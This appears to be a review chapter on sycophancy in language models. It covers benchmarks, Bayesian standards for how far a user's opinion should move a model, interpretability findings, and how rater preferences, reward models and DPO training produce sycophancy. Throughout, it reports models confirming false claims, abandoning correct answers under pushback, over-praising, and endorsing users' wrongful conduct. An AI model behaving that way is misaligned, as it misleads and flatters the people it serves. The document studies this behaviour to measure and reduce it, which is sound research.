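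### Four kinds of sycophancy

Most tests look for one of four behaviours. Each needs its own comparison to show that the user made the difference.

| Behaviour | Example | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | The user says the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model confirms it | The same question without the opinion |
| Giving way under pushback | The model answers Canberra, the user objects, and the model switches to Sydney | The same conversation with a neutral follow-up |
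| Excessive praise | The user shares an ordinary poem, and the model calls it brilliant | The same poem, presented as a stranger's |
| Endorsing conduct | The user admits reading a sister's diary, and the model calls this justified | The same events, described by someone else |

Users may want to hear something other than what they believe. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". The response contradicts the user's stated belief but still reassures them. Cheng and colleagues call affirming users' actions, perspectives or self-image *social sycophancy*.

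Other researchers divide sycophancy into narrower behaviours. ELEPHANT, a benchmark described in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), gives separate scores for emotional validation, indirect answers and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes excessive agreement from excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. An example of mirroring might be a model summarising a tax proposal in the terms the user's political party prefers, without agreeing with any particular claim.

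### How far an opinion should move a model

Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and its *credence* (degree of belief) in the user's answer is 0.10 before the user says anything. Suppose also that users are four times as likely to assert that answer when it is true as when it is false (for example, 40% versus 10% of the time).

Out of 1,000 such questions, the answer is true in 100 and false in 900. Users assert it in 40 of the true cases and 90 of the false ones, so it is true in 40 of the 130 cases where a user asserts it. A user's assertion should therefore raise the model's credence from 0.10 to about 0.31.

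Bayes' rule gives the same result more directly:

odds after the opinion = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

Users assert the answer 4 times as often when it is true as when it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:9 by 4 gives odds of 4:9, which is a credence of 4/13, or about 0.31.

The user's opinion should therefore have some effect, and perhaps make the model sound less certain. But the model's original answer still has a credence of 0.69, so the model shouldn't switch. Raising its credence in the user's answer to 0.70 would mean giving the user's opinion a likelihood ratio of 21.

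A better-informed user's opinion could justify a switch. With a ratio of 36, it would raise the same starting credence of 0.10 to 0.80. An ordinary user's opinion can also justify a switch if the model was already unsure. Suppose the user's answer has a credence of 0.10, the model's top answer has 0.18, and many other answers share the rest. With the original ratio of 4, the user's answer rises to 0.31 and the model's falls to 0.14. Changing an answer is therefore not sycophantic in itself.

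The same calculation applies to pushback. If users object to wrong answers four times as often as to right ones, one objection should lower the model's credence in its answer from 0.90 to 0.69. Repeating the objection adds little evidence, because the user is probably relying on the same information. If the model treated each repetition as equally strong new evidence, its credence in the user's answer would reach 0.64 after two objections and 0.88 after three.

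### Measuring departures from the standard

Researchers rarely know how reliable a user is or how confident a model was at the start. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing the probabilities that models state under three conditions. The models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. Each model gave one probability after receiving some evidence, another when the prompt added that a named person believed in the outcome, and a third when the prompt attributed that belief to the user instead ("I believe").

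The table converts their results into multiples of the odds, so 1 means no change.

| Model | Adding a named person's opinion | Replacing that person with "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.96 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.38 | 1.08 |
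| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

Every model gave the user's opinion more weight than a named person's. The difference was large in the smallest models and slight in Claude Haiku 4.5, where it would raise a credence of 0.50 only to 0.52. GPT-4o mini responded mostly to the presence of an opinion, whoever held it. Some extra weight may be justified if users know more about the situation than a randomly named person.

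Atwell and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to calculate what each model's probability should have been, given its own estimates of how strong the evidence was. The user's opinion moved a model further from this standard when the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually brought it closer when the model had underreacted. Both results largely follow from arithmetic, since a push in one direction increases an overestimate and reduces an underestimate. The calculation also leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that gave the opinion exactly the weight it deserved would still count as departing from the standard.

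Newer models also give weight to users' claims, but they give more weight to claims from more trustworthy sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5), giving each one multiple-choice questions that it had already answered correctly. The researchers added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it. Models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

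Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is a failure within a useful process, in which models revise their answers as new information arrives. To test whether models were instead trying to please the user, they told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions, which is evidence against the simple explanation that models agree only when the user will see the answer. But the researchers also told the models in both conditions that only factual accuracy would affect the score, which may have reduced any difference. Models that learned to agree because it pleased people might also keep doing so when the user won't see the answer.

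Shapira and colleagues' figures also show why a low sycophancy score can be misleading. They compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as trustworthy. On half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the trustworthy source's answer |
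|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic if we consider only its responses to the user, but it also ignored most suggestions from the better source, including correct ones. Both models adopted the source's answer only about 1.3 times as often as the user's. Similarly, telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the influence of trustworthy sources as well as that of users.

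### Suggested answers and "Are you sure?"

Many of the best-known figures come from simpler tests, which count how often a model's answer changes. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues (2024) with the first formal tests of whether models confirm users' mistaken beliefs. In some of these tests the prompt suggested an answer, while in others the user challenged the model's earlier answer with words such as "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Even weakly expressed beliefs could move models towards agreement.

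*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues that added statements such as "I believe the answer is X" to questions. Models from seven families agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. To interpret such a rate, we need to know how often the models would have given those wrong answers anyway, so researchers often first ask each question without the opinion and keep only the questions the model gets right.

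In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged answers from ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to mathematical and medical questions. They counted a change as *progressive* if a wrong answer became right and *regressive* if a right answer became wrong. Overall, they counted 58.19% of cases as sycophantic (43.52% progressive and 14.66% regressive), so about three-quarters of these changes corrected a wrong answer.

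The 14.66% is a share of all cases, not just those where the model's initial answer was correct. If half of the initial answers had been correct, for example, the models would have abandoned about 29% of their correct answers. According to *PARROT* (2025), the challenges became stronger as the test went on, and challenges presented in advance had more effect than those made during the conversation.

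Yang and colleagues score only regressive changes, on the grounds that progressive ones are not clearly errors. This is sensible for measuring harm, but it doesn't quite measure sycophancy. Researchers need to judge changes by the information available to the model at the time, as Shapira and colleagues also argue, and that information doesn't include whether a change is an improvement. In the example with a credence of 0.10, switching to the user's answer is unjustified even if the user happens to be right. And a model that accepts strong but misleading evidence may change a correct answer to a wrong one without being sycophantic.

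Some sycophancy may involve no false statement. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot could provide 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule. Examples like this are accurate, but they may make the participant more confident in the wrong rule.

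When a chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found it, similar to the 8.4% with a version the researchers had instructed to confirm participants' guesses. GPT-5.1 may have chosen examples to fit the guesses, or it may tend to produce regular sequences anyway. With a version instructed to praise participants' thinking, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did not appear to lower the success rate further.

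### Endorsing what users have done

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for advice. They used 3,027 prompts covering general questions and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. They chose only posts where the verdict went against the poster. They also used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

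Their headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Judging by the charts, this means 49 percentage points, not a relative increase, which would raise the human rate of 39% on the general questions to only 58%. For those questions, each bar gives a model's difference from the human baseline, and the average difference is 48. The Reddit chart uses the same kind of label and has an average difference of 51, but a relative increase can't be calculated there because the human baseline is 0%.

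Press accounts differ on this. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) applies the phrase "49% more often" to the general and Reddit prompts together, and 49 is roughly the average of the 48- and 51-point differences. The Decoder puts the models 38 to 55 percentage points above the human baseline on general questions. If the differences are in percentage points, as seems almost certain, the models endorsed users about 87% of the time on those questions, more than twice the human rate.

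That 87% is a share of explicit verdicts, not of all responses. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), under the same title, the main analysis excluded neutral responses and implicit endorsements. This left only 885 of the 3,027 responses for a typical model. The researchers also reported there that the pattern was the same when they counted responses in other ways.

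The Reddit comparison is useful because the readers are strangers who usually have little to gain from pleasing the poster, and it shows that models often excuse conduct that such readers condemn. But the human rate is 0% only because the researchers selected only posts where the verdict went against the poster. If a second group of readers agreed with 80% of those verdicts, they would side with the poster in the other 20% and look sycophantic by the same measure.

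The 2025 version also reports that the models had to give one of two verdicts on each Reddit post. A model that guessed at random would have sided with the poster about half the time, so an average of 51% could reflect poor judgement instead of a tendency to please. Posts where readers supported the poster would help to separate these explanations. A model that sided with 95% of those posters and 51% of the others would be distinguishing between the two groups, but a model that sided with 51% of both would not.

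A Reddit baseline also can't establish what a model ought to answer. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2025 that the human responses in their study probably reflect prevailing American norms. The voters read only one side of each conflict.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how sycophantic advice affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a response to it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right (1.03 points on a seven-point scale) and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends (0.49 points). Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more.

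According to the 2025 version, the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore shows that approval and condemnation affect people differently, but not how sycophantic advice compares with balanced advice or with no advice.

Users can't easily identify sycophancy. Stanford University reports that participants considered sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots equally objective. Researchers often use other language models to judge it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), such judges gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest sycophancy scores, and Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus moderate-to-high ones. The judges' ratings on the scale's six questions were highly consistent with one another, but this doesn't show that people would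 give the same ratings. Batzner and colleagues criticise the field for neglecting human perception.

### Where the evidential test fails

The evidential test assumes that the user's opinion is evidence about some fact. It is hard to apply to a question like whether kindness matters more than honesty, because we would need to know how often users give a particular answer when it is true. That frequency doesn't exist if the question has no correct answer, and even if such questions do have correct answers, nobody has an agreed list of them from which to calculate it.

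The right advice can also depend on the user's values. Whether someone should take a job far from home depends partly on how much they care about living near their family. A model that gives two people different advice may be responding to a real difference between them.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) measures sycophancy without needing a correct answer by comparing two responses from the same model to the same account. The model first comments on the actions of an unspecified narrator, then responds as if the narrator were the user. The study counts it as sycophancy if the model judges the actions more favourably in the second response.

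This comparison tests the user's influence more directly than a Reddit vote does, because the same model judges the same conduct both times. But it can't detect a model that approves of everyone's behaviour, since such a model would be consistent. Atwell and colleagues' method has a similar limit when they apply it to moral judgements. It can show that a model's probabilities conflict with one another, but consistent probabilities may still rest on poor moral judgement.

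### One cause or several behaviours?

The behaviours grouped under "sycophancy" might come from a single tendency to please users or have little in common inside the model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues looked inside the model for separate traces of three behaviours: sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and exaggerated praise. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user gave no opinion.

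For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's activations over responses that showed it and subtracted the average over responses that didn't. The result is a *direction*, a pattern of increases and decreases in activation that accompanies the behaviour. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, with 1 meaning they are the same and 0 meaning they are unrelated.

In early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in all layers.

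The researchers then tested whether adding these directions to the model's activations changed its output. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by about 17 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest change in either of the other two behaviours averaged about 1 point. The behaviours were less separable in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where adding the praise direction changed praise by 39 points and one of the other behaviours by 8.

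These results show that researchers can increase one behaviour without much effect on the others, but not that a model has a mechanism specifically for sycophancy. The user's claim is true in one kind of agreement and false in the other, so the two directions may differ simply because the model represents true and false statements differently. The researchers also wrote the praise and inserted it into responses, so the praise direction may not match what happens when a model praises users unprompted. They acknowledge that how sycophantic agreement relates to broader properties such as honesty remains an open question.

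Comparisons of behaviour also suggest that a model's sycophancy in one setting is a poor predictor of its sycophancy in another. *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 between scores on the parts of another benchmark, Syco-bench, so a model's score on one part accounted for less than 9% of the variation in scores on another. Noise in the tests could also have caused these low correlations. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that agreement with false claims shares a mechanism with overly positive feedback or excessive validation.

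Even if the mechanisms are separate, the behaviours could still have a common cause in training. Raters who like pleasant responses might favour both praise and agreement, and training could produce a different mechanism for each. Changing the ratings might then reduce both behaviours, while intervening on one mechanism would leave the other in place. A developer who reports that a model has become less sycophantic therefore needs to say which behaviour they measured.

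## How human feedback produces sycophancy

In the usual account of sycophancy, human raters favour agreement, the reward model learns this preference from them, and training on the reward model's scores teaches the assistant to agree. Researchers have to test each step separately, because a reward model could favour agreement for reasons unrelated to the raters, and an assistant could learn to agree without being rewarded for it.

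### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the first link on hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature scored +1 if the first response had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the probability that crowdworkers would prefer a response, with the other 22 held fixed.

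The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so a response that matched the user's beliefs would win at most about 56 of 100 comparisons with an otherwise similar one. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

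These correlations in existing data don't show whether raters favoured agreement when the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined this in three datasets, including hh-rlhf. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

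| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the agreement that raters prefer is with claims that deserve it. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on responses from different models. Its voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly favoured disagreement. Whether raters reward sycophancy therefore depends on who they are, what they are rating and what instructions they have.

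Raters can also contribute to sycophancy without ever approving a false claim. If users are usually right, the better response usually agrees with them, so a model may learn that agreement itself earns a reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, which has the structure of a spurious correlation. In the divisor experiment, a model that had confirmed only correct answers in training went on to confirm wrong ones, which shows that this can happen.

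Alternatively, raters may be unable to tell which response is right. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers without internet access two responses to each, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were judging replies to someone else, so their mistakes suggest that they found the false response convincing rather than that they enjoyed being agreed with. Letting raters check facts would help with this problem but might do little about a preference for agreement.

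A rater can also be a language model applying written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because criteria based on them seemed likely to favour sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model with criteria that either emphasised or played down each value. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasised the values than when they played them down. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that such criteria can cause sycophancy but not that they usually do.

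### How a preference becomes a reward

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater's choice between two responses depends on the difference between their rewards. If raters choose response *a* over response *b* with probability *P*, then

*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = log(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

A response that raters choose over its rival 60% of the time gets a reward 0.41 higher, and one they choose 99% of the time gets a reward 4.60 higher.

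In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues use this relation to work out when raters' choices produce a reward for agreement. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they consider only *mixed pairs*, in which one response agrees with the belief and the other corrects it. The *mixed-pair bias statistic* is the average log odds, over all such pairs, that raters choose the agreeing response. If data is unlimited and raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this statistic equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of corrections.

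A majority preference for agreement is not enough to make the statistic positive. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses are pleasant, and that raters choose each of these over a correction 60% of the time. The remaining tenth also give dangerous advice, and raters choose them only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing response in about 54% of mixed pairs, but the statistic is

0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09.

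Agreeing responses therefore have a lower average reward than corrections, because a few heavy defeats outweigh many narrow wins.

The sign of the statistic predicts the effect of training only when optimisation is weak. At strength 1, each pleasant response has 1.5 times the weight of a correction, and each dangerous one has 0.01 times. Agreeing responses have an average of 1.35 times the weight of a correction, so agreement becomes more common despite its lower average reward. Training nearly eliminates the dangerous responses, but the increase in pleasant ones is larger.

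Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement with a false belief because the agreeing response seems kinder or because they hold the same belief. If shared belief matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. They do not test this conjecture. The Chatbot Arena result fits it, because voters there judge responses to their own prompts, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

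### What reward models favour

In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward models scored correction higher than agreement on most prompts, but scored agreement higher on roughly 30 to 40%. Agreement scored higher slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one, and the rates were similar across reward models with different designs. The researchers did not examine the comparisons used to train these models, so the result doesn't show that raters caused agreement to score higher on those prompts.

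Sharma and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a correction with no explanation. Much of that could be because the model gave detailed responses higher scores. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

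A reward model may score a false response highly because it lacks the information to detect the error. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by keeping only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a user suggestion.

| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer | Favoured the user's right answer |
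|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The wrong suggestions often changed the ranking, even in recent reward models. The result for DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, is harder to interpret. It had ranked all of these correct answers first, but it stopped doing so in 40% of cases when the user suggested the correct answer. Any extra text may disrupt its rankings, so deference may not explain all of its 63%.

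Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. Like Vennemeyer and colleagues, they found a direction for each feature by comparing a model's average activations with and without it. Before the model computed a score, they subtracted the part of its activations along this direction. The method reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, with little effect on the reward models' general accuracy. When applied to agreement, it could not reduce the models' support for users' wrong answers without also reducing support for their right answers or causing other problems.

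One explanation is that the direction represents agreement in general, whether or not the user deserves it. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports this for a similar direction in a language model. A reward model might well learn to represent agreement this way if most of the agreement in its training data was deserved, but neither experiment tested where the representation came from.

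### Training on the scores

Sharma and colleagues tested how a reward model affects an assistant's sycophancy by using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model. This selection made the assistant less likely to change an answer to match the user's suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But both kinds of sycophancy were rarer still when the researchers inserted a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it.

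The original reward model therefore led to less sycophancy than no selection, but more than a reward model that gave more weight to truth. When the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the original reward model to select from 4,096 responses, about 75% of the selected responses to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. An ideal reward model that always favoured the truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

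Reinforcement learning had different effects from selection. As this training went on, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether the user liked them. Both behaviours were present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model had not caused all of the sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues inferred that earlier training had probably contributed. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

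### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. By that Sunday the company had concluded that the new version was not behaving as intended. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

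OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

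The two accounts are good evidence that the update caused the change, since OpenAI observed the behaviour in the new version and responded by restoring the old one. They are weaker evidence about which part of the update was responsible. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that changes which had looked beneficial separately might have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI published no measurements of versions with only some of the changes.

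To identify the cause, OpenAI would have had to train several versions of the model, each without the new reward or one of the other changes. If the changes interacted, it would also have had to test combinations. Outsiders can't run these comparisons because they lack the data and the intermediate models. Later research makes memory, one of the other changes, a plausible cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

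The episode also complicates the simple account of human feedback. If OpenAI is right, one reward signal restrained sycophancy while another encouraged it, and the result depended on their relative weights.

### Does feedback create sycophancy or amplify it?

If base models already agree with users too much, human feedback may only strengthen a tendency learned in pretraining. Internet text contains many conversations between people who agree with each other, so a model that predicts such text could learn to follow a stated opinion with agreement.

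Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave models a passage in which a user described their views, followed by a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view, even without reinforcement learning. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a later test on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce this. The results may differ because the first group of models had already had some training as polite assistants, or because of the pretraining data.

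*Locating Sycophancy* compares 13 base and post-trained models and argues that some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure sycophancy. Most tests count how often a model changes its answer, which depends on both how far the user's opinion moves the model and how firmly the model initially held its answer. Suppose two models each choose between two answers, and the user's opinion multiplies the odds of the user's answer by 4. A model that gave its own answer a probability of 90% still gives it 69% afterwards and keeps it. A model that started at 70% drops to 37% and switches. The second model looks more sycophantic, although the opinion had the same effect on the odds in both. The paper finds that post-training changes how firmly models hold their answers far more than it changes the effect of the user's opinion.

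Different kinds of sycophancy may also arise at different stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which a model began, within the first few billion tokens of pretraining, to favour answers suggested in the prompt. Another study examined whether models abandon a correct answer when a user merely challenges it. This behaviour was largely absent from the base models where it could be measured, but present after post-training.

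That distinction helps to explain why Yang and colleagues found nearly all of the final sycophancy score already present before preference training. They used three of Perez and colleagues' benchmarks, which state the user's views in the prompt, so they did not test whether a model gives way to a challenge. They also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data by measuring how strongly each dataset activated a direction associated with it. In all three model families, the four datasets that activated the direction most strongly were collections of example responses, not preference data. Strong activation doesn't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour, particularly if the direction also responds to deserved agreement.

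Creating a behaviour and amplifying it are less different than they sound. Under the formula for how rewards change outputs, optimisation can't produce a response that the starting model never gives, so in that idealised setting feedback always amplifies. But feedback may make a behaviour common that was previously too rare to matter. Pretraining and feedback would then both be training causes, because the behaviour would not have become common if either had been missing.

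### Sycophancy from neutral data

Preference training can also increase sycophancy when nothing in the data appears to favour it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. Its preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO makes each preferred response more likely, and each rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model.

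The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. A user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to a textbook. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

For about half of the DPO data, the developers took every preferred response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They assumed the large model's responses would be better, and no person or model compared them. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Training on this half alone produced a model that did so 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

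They then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Six other methods that use pairs of responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase, so the contrast between the teachers seems to matter more than imitating the better one.

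Almost nothing in the data would teach this directly. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 examples included a factual correction by the user. A language model judged that 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. The data also rewarded accuracy, at least when just one response in a pair endorsed a premise. That response was preferred only 10.6% of the time when the premise was false and 87.3% of the time when it was true.

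The researchers also could not find a small set of harmful examples. They ranked the examples by how closely each one's effect on the activations matched the change DPO had made, but removing up to 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar failure with OLMo 3, where removing 30,000 pairs had only a slight effect.

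The mathematics of DPO suggests how the transfer could work. When one teacher writes all the preferred responses and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

log(probability that the preferred teacher gives the response ÷ probability that the rejected teacher gives it).

The implied reward is defined for every prompt, including those not in the data. If a user objects to a correct answer, Qwen3-32B is far more likely than Qwen3-0.6B to give way, so giving way has a high implied reward. A model that learned the general difference between the teachers would also learn to give way. But nobody has explained how ordinary examples convey so much about behaviour under pressure.

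The trained model may also be learning something other than sycophancy. Larger models in these families tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio of sycophancy rates partly reflects the difference in size. The trained model might acquire some broader trait of large models that makes it defer more often. The experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

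Even so, the result shows that preference training can increase sycophancy without raters preferring agreement. It doesn't refute Shapira and colleagues' formula, because DPO's implied reward may well be higher for giving way on the test prompts, but it challenges the assumption that such a reward must come from comparisons in which the agreeing response was preferred.

It also shows that the effect of preference training depends on how developers build the data. In Tülu 3, another open model, sycophancy fell slightly during the original DPO stage, which used responses from many models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

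### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that could also test their account. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to stop such agreement from becoming more common than in the starting model.

If agreeing responses have an average weight of *m*₁ and corrections have *m*₀, a penalty of λ multiplies *m*₁ by e^(−βλ), where β is the strength of optimisation. Agreement stays at its original share when the two averages are equal, which gives

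λ = (1/β) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀).

If *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀, no penalty is needed. In the example with pleasant and dangerous responses, the averages at strength 1 were 1.35 and 1, so the penalty is log 1.35, or 0.30. All agreeing responses lose the same amount, so pleasant ones still score above dangerous ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that do not increase agreement, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the policy that training would have produced without it.

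They have not tested the penalty in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-*N* selection. That result is useful to a developer, but it is little evidence of what originally caused the sycophancy, because a large enough penalty will reduce almost any behaviour, whatever produced it.

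In a better test, the researchers would calculate the exact penalty, λ, from the reward model before training and predict that agreement will stay at its starting level. If agreement still rose, something other than the measured reward for it would have to be contributing, such as generalisation from prompts where users were right. The researchers could also apply a penalty of the same size to an unrelated attribute, to check that changing the reward doesn't reduce sycophancy by itself.

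Either use requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, a trained classifier, or a measurement of the model's activations. All of these can make mistakes, because a response can support a belief without endorsing it, by leaving out the evidence against it. Training against an unreliable detector could teach the assistant to agree in ways that the detector misses. Sycophancy would then appear to fall, and the test would seem to confirm the account when it had not.

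The developer also has to know which users are wrong. A detector that recognises only agreement would penalise a model for agreeing with a user who correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. When Fein and colleagues removed the agreement direction, they lost support for correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Even a perfect sycophancy detector might find little to penalise in data like OLMo 3's, where preferred and rejected responses agreed with users about equally often. Training would have to include conversations in which users challenge the assistant, and apply the penalty to how it responds.

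## Correct answers and what explains them

Agreeing with a user who happens to be right, as in the Canberra example, is only one way a model can reach a correct answer.

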